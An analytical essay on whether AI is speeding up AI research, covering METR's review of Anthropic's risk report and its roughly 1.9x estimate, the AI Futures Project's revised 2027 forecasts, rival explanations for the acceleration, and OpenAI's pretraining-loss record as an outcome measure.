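The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

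By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Her reading is reasonable but depends on two questions of interpretation. The first is how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If the total pace has to double and AI only has to be the main reason, METR's central estimate meets the threshold. If AI alone has to double the pace, the estimate falls slightly short, since 80% of a doubling gives 1.8x.

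The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a doubling relative to METR's baseline would be only a 1.67x increase by the policy's standard. METR warned that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

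None of the available measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x, and the confidence interval for AECI alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would use this evidence better if its precautions increased gradually over that range instead of depending on whether its estimate is above or below 2x.

### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x gives this figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

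The update focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. He and his coauthors now all think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main data |
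|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's assessment |
| Extending the recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Capability scores, with or without self-reports |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far AI automates its research | Late 2027 | Company ratings |
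| Extending reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |

Reported uplift gives the latest date in the table, so the move to 2027 doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues think these self-reports may be too optimistic, but that their exponential extrapolation may be too cautious.

Under the third method, scepticism about self-reports can make the forecast earlier. The forecast is December 2027 if the reported uplift figures are accurate, but July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago and all of the speedup is recent. As in the bias table, a lower starting point makes growth steeper.

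The February 2027 result is the easiest to question. It comes from keeping only the model's simulation runs with a 1.7x acceleration and looking at when they reached the milestone. Fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's settings had an acceleration that large, so the date depends on unusual runs. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026 moved the date later.

Filtering also treats the 1.7x as certain, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7x, and 20% of the time if it were lower. Someone who initially saw a 4% chance that the contribution was at least 1.7x should then raise that to about 14%, whereas filtering raises it to 100%. The authors instead concluded that their model had been wrong. That is defensible, since METR had seen far more evidence than the authors had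 when they set the model's inputs. But they could not determine what was wrong with the model, so there is little reason to trust its exact dates.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The trend in Anthropic's models might have a cause unrelated to coding agents. In a LessWrong thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024) pointed out in response to METR's report that progress in OpenAI's models accelerated similarly in mid-to-late 2024. That acceleration came with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, and agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

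This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. It also fits the smaller acceleration of 1.4x across all developers, because their models did not all start improving faster at the same time.

METR partly allows for this, since it thinks other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace continued through 2026, and METR's evidence on this is redacted. Future data could help settle it, because a single improvement in training should lead to steady progress at the new rate, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, whereas compounding help from AI should speed progress up further.

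A second possibility is that Mythos was an unusually large step. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. AI could still have caused the steeper slope, but the acceleration would be smaller than METR's 1.9x. The distinction matters for a forecast because, unlike a one-time jump, a steeper slope keeps adding to progress.

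METR's result surprised some people who follow these data closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thinks people should have paid more attention to what the companies were already saying. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put its speedup at 1.5x or more. In this case, a forecaster who accepted the company's formal statements would have come closer to METR's estimate than one who heavily discounted them.

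### Pretraining loss as an outcome measure

Forecasters can avoid questions about hours and code altogether by measuring how good the resulting models are. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training in reasoning or following instructions. Expressed as log-perplexity, it is

loss = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability the model gave to each correct token)

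where N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own repositories that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

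Unlike self-reports, the measure doesn't depend on people remembering how long a task took or imagining doing it by hand, and inflating the figures on a usage dashboard doesn't affect it. However, OpenAI chose the test data and ran the tests, so outsiders have to trust the published numbers.

Loss depends on a model's size and the computing power used to train it, as well as on the methods used, so the sevenfold change doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Loss also doesn't show who or what came up with better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research.

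A rough calculation suggests that this could explain much of the acceleration. If the new rate lasted nine months, loss fell by about 0.12. Adding the two previous years at the old rate gives a total fall of about 0.16 over 2.75 years, or 0.059 a year, which is about 2.7 times the old rate instead of seven. More computing power and AI assistance could each account for some of the rest.

Loss can also miss a great deal of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models improved mainly through later training, especially in reasoning.

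Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An acceleration that came from better reinforcement learning, which is the explanation nostalgebraist proposes for Anthropic, would therefore not show up in the loss.

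Different outcome measures can also show different trends. OpenAI's loss has a sharp break in 2026, but two capability indices, ECI and MCI, do not. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For example, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without gaining as much from long reasoning.

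Outcome measures can still test self-reports. Suppose labour uplift at Anthropic really rose from 4x in April 2026 to 12x in October. If methods improve with the square root of labour and account for half of overall progress, AI's speedup of capabilities progress would have risen from 1.5x to 2.2x. AECI should have risen noticeably faster in the autumn than in the spring. METR's main estimate uses a single rate for the whole period since October 2025, and Anthropic trains too few models in six months to measure such a change precisely. Another year of scores for internal models should be enough to show the difference.
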